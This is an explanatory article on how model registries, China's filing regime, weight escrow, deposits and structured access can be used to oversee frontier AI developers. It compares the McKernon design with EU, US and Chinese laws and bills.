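# Model Registries and Weight Escrow in the Oversight of Frontier AI

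## What registries, filings, escrow and deposits are

A model registry is an official list of artificial intelligence models or of the companies that develop them. Weight escrow is an arrangement in which someone other than the developer keeps a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and hands it over only under certain conditions. Both are among the tools a public authority can use to keep track of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. China already requires companies to file documents about their AI services, researchers and legislators elsewhere have proposed registries, and a few bills would give a government the weights. Such measures can serve safety oversight or give a state control over the technology, and a measure's name alone does not show which it does. For example, "registration" can mean filling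 in a form or waiting for permission, and a "deposit" can go to a neutral company or to a ministry.

### Weights and the service around them

A chatbot answers a question by turning the text into numbers and doing a long series of calculations on them. The weights are other numbers used in those calculations, and nobody chooses them by hand. *What are Weights?*, a short definition from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, explains that an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them during training to reduce the model's errors, and that the finished model is one particular setting of billions of them.

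A finished model is stored as two files, a small one that specifies its architecture and a much larger one that contains its weights, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters together with their architecture, because the parameters cannot produce anything without a specification of how to apply them. An authority that received only the large file might therefore be unable to run the model.

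Anyone who can read the files can copy them. An intruder can copy the weights without altering the original, so the owner may never notice the theft, as the trade publication SecurityWeek notes. Developers also cannot recall weights they have published. *AI Model Weights*, part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its weights and behaviour. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it can remove safeguards.

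Copying a model's weights also does not take the model out of use, unlike impounding a lorry. After a state takes a copy, the developer still has the original and can go on selling the service.

That service contains a good deal more than weights. Sun and colleagues define an AI system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. In a typical chatbot the other parts include:

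- the system prompt, a standing text of instructions that the developer puts in front of each conversation;
- filters that screen what users send and what the model returns;
- databases from which the service retrieves documents while it runs;
- tools, such as a search engine, that the model can call on.

Sun and colleagues count something as part of the model, rather than only the system, if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. A system prompt does not qualify because it is text. A filter may qualify if it is a trained network. Some fine-tuning methods freeze the original weights and attach an adapter, a small set of additional trained numbers. The adapter counts as part of the model, although a careless depositor could easily leave it out.

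Companies draw the line between a model and the system built around it in different places. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and moved to "System Cards" from GPT-4 onwards, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product. Where the line falls can affect who is held responsible for harm. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added at the system level had drawn out the behaviour.

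### Five instruments

The instruments differ in who holds what, who may look at it, and what sets them in motion.

| Instrument | Who holds what | Who may look | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The authority holds information; the developer keeps the model | The authority, and the public if the list is open | A coming release, then fixed dates for updates |
| Filing | The authority holds documents; the developer keeps the model and provides a service for testing | The authority's reviewers and testers | A coming launch, which may have to wait for acceptance |
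| Escrow | An independent custodian holds a copy of weights or code | Nobody, apart from agreed checks, until release | A release condition, such as the developer's insolvency |
| Deposit with an authority | The authority holds a copy of the weights | Whoever the authority's rules allow | A duty or agreement to hand over the copy; later use may need no further event |
| Structured access | The developer keeps the weights | Named examiners, for agreed tasks and a limited time | An agreement or order to examine the model, often before release |

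*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest design for a **registry**, a central government database of frontier models. Developers would have to register each model before deploying it publicly and check its entry twice a year. An entry would include the model's size, its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), its data sources, and the results of the developer's own evaluations (structured tests of what the model can do). The developer already has most of this information. An entry is therefore the developer's own description of the model, and the developer has the most to gain from a favourable one.

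In a **filing**, the developer submits documents together with a working service, so that officials can question the service and check its answers against the documents. Some filings only notify the authority, while others, such as those under China's *bei'an* procedure, can require the authority's acceptance before launch.

**Escrow** comes from the software trade, where customers who depend on a program fear that its supplier will go out of business. *Software escrow*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the usual arrangement, in which the supplier, the customer and a neutral agent sign an agreement. The supplier deposits the source code with the agent, who releases it to the customer if an agreed trigger occurs. *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's information technology agency (VITA), lists possible triggers, including the end of support and signs that the supplier is financially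 unstable. The arrangement counts as escrow because the custodian is independent of both sides and the parties wrote down the release condition beforehand.

In a **deposit with an authority**, the developer gives the weights directly to the body that oversees it, with no independent custodian. The only limits on what the authority does with the weights are the rules it works under. Those rules could copy part of escrow, for instance by keeping the deposit sealed until a serious accident, but outsiders would have to trust the authority not to open it early.

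**Structured access** lets people use a model without moving its weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for services that don't give users enough information to rebuild or alter the model. Shevlane was thinking mainly of customers, but the arrangement also suits examiners. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts examiners' access into three levels. With black-box access, an examiner sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access exposes the full internal computation and allows fine-tuning. Some grey-box and white-box tools can run through an interface that doesn't hand over the weights.

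*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Someone who holds the weights can compute the word probabilities and run any black-box test, whereas someone with only black-box access cannot recover the weights. In principle, a deposit therefore gives an authority everything that structured access to the model would, but the examiner's time and information matter too. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods range from less than a week to more than twenty working days. They also say evaluators need internal test results and details of safeguards, which the weights do not contain.

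A licence differs from all five because it gives officials the power to refuse or withdraw permission. In a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham asked for "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) notes that such a scheme requires a dedicated agency and clear criteria or standards for judging models before they reach the market, all of which would take months or years to set up. McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave licensing out of their registry. They would fine developers who fail to register and make businesses check that any frontier model they use is on the list. This is an enforceable duty to report, as long as the authority must register every model whose developer submits a complete and accurate form. If officials may reject a complete form because they dislike the model, the registry is in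 effect a licence, as is a filing that needs acceptance before launch.

Engineers also use "model registry" in an unrelated sense. Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries*, a 2024 review of regulation, distinguishes government registries from the private databases that developers use to store trained models and compare training runs. These databases are a form of version control, and no authority sees them unless it obtains access by other means.

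### Learning and power

Two questions sort these instruments better than their names do. What does the authority learn? And what does it become able to do?

Shevlane draws a similar distinction between governing what people know about an AI system and governing what they can do with it. A country can disclose how many warheads it has without giving anyone a warhead, but knowledge and use are harder to separate for software, because the file that describes the tool is also the tool. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs its makers at Microsoft considered often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code for producing text. Users either could not make it talk at all or found substitute code online and could run the full chatbot. No partial disclosure of the files would have allowed only the good uses.

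A deposit gives an authority both knowledge and power, whether or not anyone wanted it to have both, while a registry gives it only knowledge. Structured access tries to let the authority learn from testing a model without being able to copy it.

"Power" here can be practical or legal. Practical power is the ability to run, alter, copy or pass on a model, and legal power is the ability to demand a test, impose a fine or forbid a release. A copy of the weights gives its holder practical power over that copy but no legal power over the developer, and a statute can give legal power to an authority that has never held a weight file.

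### Three test cases

The first kind of registry has a keeper who can only receive entries. If a developer enters a new model and one of its own test results looks alarming, the keeper learns of the result but cannot ask for the underlying data, test the model or delay the release. The keeper also cannot tell whether the rest of the entry is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "verification" for confirming that a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is correct. In this sense, the keeper can verify only what the developer chooses to show.

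A registry may still be useful. McKernon and colleagues point to ordinary company registration, which requires a company to name a person who can accept legal papers and so makes it possible to sue the company. A court or legislature could use a registry of models to find out whom to contact and which models a new rule would cover. The registry's value for safety then depends on another body that reads it and has the power its keeper lacks.

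Suppose an authority held the weights of every frontier model in a perfectly secure vault, but nobody on its staff knew how to run a model. It would learn only the size of the files, and could not tell whether they contained working models. For this reason, VITA advises software customers to have an escrow deposit checked by building the program from the deposited code and testing it. The equivalent for weights would be to load them on suitable hardware with the right architecture and see whether they behave like the model the developer sells. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which also discusses how a government might monitor models, lists staffing, knowledge and infrastructure as things the government would need to develop, with secure storage as a further requirement. The authority in this example has only the storage, and would learn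 less than a few competent examiners given a week of structured access on the developer's own machines.

Although nobody at the authority can run the deposited file, the authority could pass it to a military laboratory or hire a contractor to run it. The deposit therefore gives the authority almost no oversight but considerable practical power in reserve. This is awkward for anyone who defends deposits on safety grounds, because the safety case depends on what the authority finds out.

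In the last case, the developer acts in good faith when it makes the deposit. It hands over the exact weights of its newest model on Monday, then changes what its customers use the next day.

After depositing a model's weights, a developer might fine-tune the model, which would leave the deposited copy out of date. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes, would reveal the difference, provided that the authority could also obtain a trustworthy fingerprint of the weights in use. The developer might instead leave the weights alone and change the system around them, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. Their examples include switching on a new tool, loosening a filter, replacing a safety classifier, and changing which model answers certain users or answers at certain times of day. Any of these can materially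 alter how easily people can misuse the service or how badly it fails. The fingerprints would still match, so the authority would not learn from them that the product had changed.

More frequent updates narrow the gap but don't close it. McKernon and colleagues ask developers to revisit registry entries twice a year, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Developers also run many models, including internal research versions and variants for particular customers, so an up-to-date deposit of the flagship may reveal little about a riskier model. Somebody also has to decide which changes require a new deposit or registration. A reader who commented on Convergence Analysis' review pointed out that if companies decide what counts as a new version, they can misuse that discretion.

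## Registries of frontier models and their developers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. Four months later, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that governments register every model at least slightly more capable than GPT-4. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former judge of California's Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They argued that governments cannot oversee models without information about them, that registration is cheap, and that other industries already do it. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea into a detailed design.

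### Seeing who is building what

In 2023, officials knew only what companies chose to tell them about generative models, and companies could only guess at what their rivals had. Hadfield and colleagues proposed requiring developers to give a secure government office a confidential description of each large model, covering its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the models and the data. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

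The register was also expected to separate honest developers, who would sign up, from those who stayed away and would deserve a closer look from law enforcement. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an authority with no other source of information cannot tell a hidden model from one that nobody has built. The ban on use helps when a developer has customers, who may ask questions, but does little about a model that a company runs only for itself.

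McKernon and colleagues propose requiring registration only before public deployment, though they accept that a model can cause harm earlier, for instance if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals the weights. Earlier registration would give officials more time, but it would need far more government capacity, and developers could not yet say what the finished model can do.

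For registered models, officials would rely on the developer's own account. McKernon and colleagues want the reported training compute to be within 10 per cent of "an independent assessment", but their registry has no inspectors to make one. A false entry could still help a prosecutor, since a lie on an official form is easier to punish than a vague claim in a company's blog post.

Hadfield and colleagues would punish inadequate or deceptive entries with "substantial penalties", including removal from the register. Because using unregistered models would be banned, removal would take the model off the market. Officials would therefore have one of the powers of a licensing agency, but they could use it only against bad disclosures, not against a model they thought dangerous.

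### The price of an entry

McKernon and colleagues keep entries cheap by asking mainly for information that developers already have. An entry would contain:

- the developer's legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact, with the model's name, status and release date;
- the model's licence, and whether users can obtain its weights, training data or source code;
- the total number of parameters and the average number in use at any one time, with the total accurate to within 10 per cent;
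- the training compute, including any later fine-tuning;
- the amount of training data, to within 5 per cent, and its types, which the developer picks from a list;
- an outline of the architecture that lets an expert tell the model from similar ones but not copy it;
- the total computing capacity of the hardware, and the name of any cloud provider;
- the measures that protect the weights, data and source code;
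- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer has run;
- a few plain sentences on the model's purpose and on other major uses that the developer has found;
- what the developer monitors after release, and how it responds to incidents.

The report deliberately leaves out the location of developers' data centres, because disclosing it could help a saboteur. Its summary lists the provenance of training data among the fields, but its detailed recommendations omit sources and copyright status for now, because companies treat that information as a commercial secret and fear lawsuits over it.

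McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to run any particular test, because they thought the science of evaluation was too young in 2024 for officials to prescribe one. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have nothing to report under that heading, and its form would be shorter than that of a developer that had checked. They also warn that officials will struggle to verify descriptions of architecture, which gives developers a reason to keep those descriptions vague.

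Repeat entries are the other burden. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and the family later grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register such a family together. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by about 20 per cent in size, training compute or training data, or did markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability. The developer would submit only a name for other versions.

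If officials applying this rule compare each version with the one before it, a developer could double a model's size through four successive increases of 19 per cent without triggering a full entry (1.19^4 is about 2.0). Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this. Fine-tuning is harder to deal with because it can greatly change a model's behaviour while barely changing its size, compute or data. Only the test of dangerous abilities could catch such a change, and McKernon and colleagues note that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist.

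### Registers in other industries

Hadfield and colleagues mention companies, securities dealers, handlers of nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. McKernon and colleagues describe several registers in detail:

- The US Food and Drug Administration registers food facilities, drug manufacturers and makers of medical devices, and it collects reports of harm from their products.
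- Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies must register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year and supply safety and toxicology data.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material, with their design, radiation safety and limits on use.
- Laboratories in the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, must report which agents they hold, who has access and how they keep them secure.

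These examples show that registration is common, but they are poor evidence that it works on its own, because officials in each case have further powers. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new drug may go on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects manufacturers. In the Select Agent Program, officials visit laboratories to check their reports and run background checks on key staff. The 2024 design adopts the reporting requirements used in these industries but does not include inspections.

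McKernon and colleagues would answer that a register comes first and other powers follow once officials know enough to use them well. They list measures it would make possible, including compulsory audits, licences, pauses in development and mandatory off switches. They say they do not intend it as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but a register would make all of these measures easier to impose, good or bad, because officials would know where to send the order. A register reduces no risk until a government adopts some of these measures.

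### Where to draw the line

A register of every AI model would be useless, so each scheme needs a threshold. Most use training compute, which developers can calculate from their hardware and training time. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.6 × 10^13 tokens for its training data. That gives about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. The model is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 that American laws and bills use.

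McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers register any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens, or that uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time. The threshold would be only 10^23 operations for models that specialise in, or have shown dangerous ability in, nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, hacking, or copying and improving themselves. They chose these numbers to exclude every model released before 2024.

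Such thresholds become outdated quickly. According to research that McKernon and colleagues cite, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight or nine months. If that pace has held since September 2024, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model from 2024 with roughly 10^25 operations. A model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover could then fall below it by a factor of ten. McKernon and colleagues expected this and called for continual revision.

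The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an official raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms when reviewing the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

Testing what a model can do would avoid the problem. Executive Order 14409, the basis of the 2026 US review of unreleased models, uses a classified threshold of cyber capability. But someone must test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

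### What the law requires

No Western government has adopted the full 2024 design. Several have adopted parts of it, usually by requiring developers to report or publish information rather than to register on a central list.

| Measure and status | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Public part | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data is mainly biological sequences | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, results of adversarial tests | Commerce Department | None | None in the order itself |
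| EU AI Act, Article 52 (applies since August 2025) | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the test | European Commission | A list of the models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, 2025) | A signatory markets a model with systemic risk | Model report: description, risk assessment, safeguards | The Commission's AI Office | Summaries where needed | None of its own |
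| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incidents | The public; the state's emergency services office for incidents | Frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a statement of ownership | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
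| FRONTIER Act, registration clause (bill of July 2026) | A model above 10^26 operations, and a developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A list of developers | $10,000 a day |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to a federal register of models. McKernon and colleagues reported in September 2024 that no model had yet reached the order's main threshold. That month, the Commerce Department proposed collecting quarterly reports from developers, including their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

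The draft EU law that Hadfield and colleagues criticised in 2023 would have put details of such models in a public database. The final AI Act imposes a narrower duty on providers, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the notice can be due during training, much earlier than under the 2024 design. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission decides, and it must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk.

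The notice itself says little about safety. The model reports promised in the Code of Practice are much fuller, and signatories must update those on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that stays out still has to meet the Act's requirements and must show the Commission in some other way that it does. (The Commission's separate powers to demand access to models belong with the laws on weights, below.)

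The EU's AI Act gives providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and it set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to postpone other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, but it did not propose to delay the notification duty.

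SB 53 does not create a registry. Developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports on their own websites, so officials who want an overview must collect them. The largest developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which covers some of what registration at release would miss. In 2026, New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to closely resemble SB 53. Its main addition is an ownership statement that large developers must file with the state.

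### The registry in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar statement under federal law. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. It would have to pay a fee for the statement and renew it every year, or sooner if its details changed or a model was transferred. This is registration rather than licensing, because the clause gives officials no ground for refusing a complete statement.

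The register would list developers rather than models. Developers would not have to include a model's size, abilities or test results in their statements. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer would only have to name holders of 50 per cent or more. Many listed companies have no such owner, so a developer that went public could go from naming many owners to naming none. The published list would show which developers had filed, but the clause does not require officials to publish the ownership details.

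The financial test also means that a laboratory could spend billions on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and never appear on the list, as long as it sold almost nothing. It would still have to report serious incidents, but a secretive laboratory with no products is the sort of developer that Hadfield and colleagues hoped a register would reveal.

A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year. That is about 1 per cent of the average yearly AI spending of the smallest developer in the large tier, and about 0.1 per cent for a developer spending $10 billion over three years. The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, and a large company would probably take a court order more seriously than the fine.

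Most of the bill's safety provisions are separate from the register. A developer must publish a report assessing catastrophic risk before or when it releases a new frontier model. Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months must also retain a government-licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organisation". This auditor judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate and reports to the Under Secretary at least every six months. It may see unredacted records and question staff.

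This partly answers the objection about self-reporting. The developer still chooses and hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, but the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the failing and the developer ignored its advice. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days at a time on a full one. The developer could challenge the order in court.

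The bill has not become law. *US HB9925* (2026), LegiScan's record of the bill, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

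*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Lori Trahan had a revised version of the bill without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, though the two were still talking. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but the revised bill does not override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are rival bills, and the MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme by requiring government approval before a release. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5061 contains another registry. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

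### A model whose weights are public

Suppose Meta had registered Llama 3.1 405B under the 2024 design, with the threshold low enough to include it, and then published the weights. The entry would be as useful as any other on the day of release, but parts of it would be of little use afterwards because Meta could not monitor or recall the copies. The security measures would protect a file that anyone could download, and changing the model's status to "withdrawn" would not take the copies out of circulation.

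If officials removed a model from the register, a ban on unregistered models would shift the burden of complying to its users. A cloud company hosting the model could comply, but McKernon and colleagues themselves doubt that prosecuting individual users would be worth the effort.

Open weights make a register more reliable in one respect, because officials can download the file, count the parameters, examine the architecture and run their own evaluations instead of taking the developer's word. They would still depend on the developer for information about training compute and training data, which the file does not record.

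Oversight therefore needs to happen before a developer publishes a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must publish a report on that assessment, but may do so at the same time as it releases the weights, when officials can no longer prevent the release. The EU's two-week rule gives more warning. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

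### A derivative made by someone else

Suppose that a small company downloads an open model whose developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it. The company uses another 10^22 operations, one 20,000th as many, to fine-tune the model, removing its safeguards and improving its hacking skills, then sells the result. McKernon and colleagues cite a real case of safeguard removal, the BadLlama experiment, in which researchers cheaply stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models.

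If a register counts only the company's own compute, the new model falls short of 10^26 operations by a factor of 10,000. It is also below the lower threshold of 10^23 that McKernon and colleagues set for models with dangerous specialities. If the register also counts the original training, the model qualifies, but so does every hobbyist's version of the same original. The wording of the FRONTIER Act suggests the wider count, since it includes the original training run together with later changes to "a preceding foundation model". The company would then have to publish a report on its model, but it would still be too small to appear on the federal list.

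The European Commission set a threshold between these extremes in its 2025 guidelines. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The threshold in this example would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, several thousand times what the company used. The rule spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but it doesn't cover the company's modification, which is the one that matters here.

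A company that modifies another developer's model could not complete the full 2024 form even if it wanted to, because only the original developer knows how much data went into the model or what hardware it used. Adding the derivative to the original developer's model family would not make sense either, since every member must meet the same security requirements. A short entry would work better, in which the company gives the original model's identifier, describes its changes and reports any tests of the altered abilities. The company could be required to file this entry when it offers the model for sale, regardless of the amount of compute used. This requirement would reach identifiable businesses, but not someone who posts the same file anonymously.

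## China's filing regime for algorithms and generative AI

China has required companies to file information about their algorithms since March 2022, and about their public chatbots since August 2023. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Developers of chatbots must give officials a working service to test, which the registries proposed in the West do not require. The Chinese rules apply to services that could influence the public, whereas American and European legislators set thresholds to identify the most capable models.

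### Three sets of rules

The CAC and three other agencies issued the first set of rules, on recommendation algorithms. According to DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the rules cover software that personalises feeds, ranks items, filters search results or dispatches work, as well as algorithms that generate content. Within ten working days of starting a service, a company must file its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. Officials have 30 working days to respond, and must accept and number any complete filing. As written, the rules require registration after launch rather than a licence. The public can look up filings on a government website, as China Justice Observer notes.

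Many of the 2022 rules protect consumers and workers. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, may not use algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably different prices, and must respect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. Other rules require companies to spread "positive energy" and forbid them to manipulate search rankings to influence public opinion. The South China Morning Post's *China's algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech's sway* presented the rules as Beijing's latest effort to limit the influence of large technology companies on views online. If a company lies in its filing, regulators can revoke the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

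The second set of rules took effect in January 2023 and covers synthetic media, such as generated or altered voices, faces and scenes. *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao [解 and 赵], 2023), a memo from the law firm Han Kun, explains that companies supplying the underlying technology now had to file, as did those running the service. Companies must also assess the security of tools that alter faces or voices, or that depict anything that may affect national security or the "national image". The CAC published its first list of synthetic media algorithms, with 41 entries, in June 2023.

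The third set is the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which it issued with six other agencies, including the ministries of education and public security. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies. Article 4 bans content that incites subversion, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography, among other things. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property. Article 17 requires some services to undergo a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules.

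In practice, the CAC runs a separate procedure for generative AI, in which officials test the service and can reject it. This is much stricter than the 2022 procedure, which would require only an after-the-fact filing for a chatbot, as it does for a video feed. Both procedures are called *bei'an* in Chinese, so they are easy to confuse. By the test set out earlier, the stricter one is in effect a licence, because a complete form is not enough to pass.

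### Who has to file

Article 17 covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase that none of the three sets of rules defines. Xie and Zhao interpret it using a 2018 regulation on internet services, which lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short videos, livestreams and similar services. The regulation also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. Xie and Zhao advise reading the phrase broadly. In their experience, a service may qualify if it is open to an unspecified public, directly or indirectly, or if its users can comment or post.

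A developer that sells only to businesses may still have to file, for instance if a customer uses the model to answer questions from the public. A trial version may count as a public service if it has enough users. A product that does little more than pass its users' questions to another company's model may also count as one.

This test does not depend on a model's size or training compute. A small model in a public chat app is covered, while a laboratory could train the country's most capable model and stay outside the Interim Measures by keeping it for research. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exemption makes sense for supervising what people read, but much less sense for catching a dangerous model before it has any users.

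Companies that must file follow one of two tracks. A developer that offers its own model to the public goes through national filing. A company whose application simply calls a model that another company has already filed only has to register with the local branch of the CAC. The *Guangzhou Guide to Algorithm Filing and to Large Model Filing and Registration* (广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引), an official guide for companies in that city, requires a safety assessment report for filing but not for registration.

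Registration, the lighter track, assumes that a tested model will remain safe inside another developer's product. The AlienChat case shows that this assumption is weak, yet the components an app's developer adds receive less scrutiny under registration than the model does under filing.

### One company's filing

A company in Guangzhou that has trained its own chatbot and wants to open it to the public first contacts the provincial branch of the CAC and collects a filing form. The information it must supply under the Guangzhou guide includes the service's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data, how the company reviews content, and where officials can download the product.

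The company then assesses itself. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, sets out how companies were to do this under the first official test standard. The company could use its own staff or hire an outside assessor. For each requirement, the company recorded whether it conformed, did not conform or was exempt, and attached evidence. A company that missed a requirement could show that another measure worked equally well, or describe how it planned to comply. If the company did the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters had to sign the report, which gave officials specific people to hold responsible.

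Along with this report, the company submits its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides details of its programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content filters switched on and one with them off.

The second account lets officials examine the model separately from the system around it, although only through its answers. If they could see only the finished product, a good filter might hide the model's bad behavior. With both accounts, they can put the same question to each and see how much the filter changes the answer.

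Provincial officials review the papers and test the service. If it fails, the company must revise its documents or adjust what the model can do, then apply again. If it passes, the application goes to the national CAC for a second review of the papers and another technical assessment. A company that fails at this stage must file again from the start. A company that succeeds receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes and the company displays in its product.

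The guide gives no timetable for this process. Xie and Zhao reported in 2023 that companies usually waited two to three months for the simpler algorithm filing, despite the legal limit of 30 working days, because they often had to correct or add to their paperwork. Companies could also face separate security assessments by the police and the industry ministry. Under the 2018 regulation, a company must reassess its service if growth in users changes the service's influence on the public, or if banned content spreads on it.

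For a large company, losing access to customers would be a more serious penalty than the small fines in the 2022 rules. In July 2023, according to Xie and Zhao, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits required in China.

### Weights and source code

China's filing rules and forms do not require developers to give the government their models, though people sometimes assume they do. Under the 2022 provisions, developers submit descriptions, a self-assessment and text for publication. The Guangzhou guide lists neither weights nor source code among the materials for a generative AI filing. Under the current test standard, assessors read documents, check records and samples of training data, interview staff and put questions to the model. Officials therefore get black-box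 access to the model, and the developer can keep the weights on its own machines throughout.

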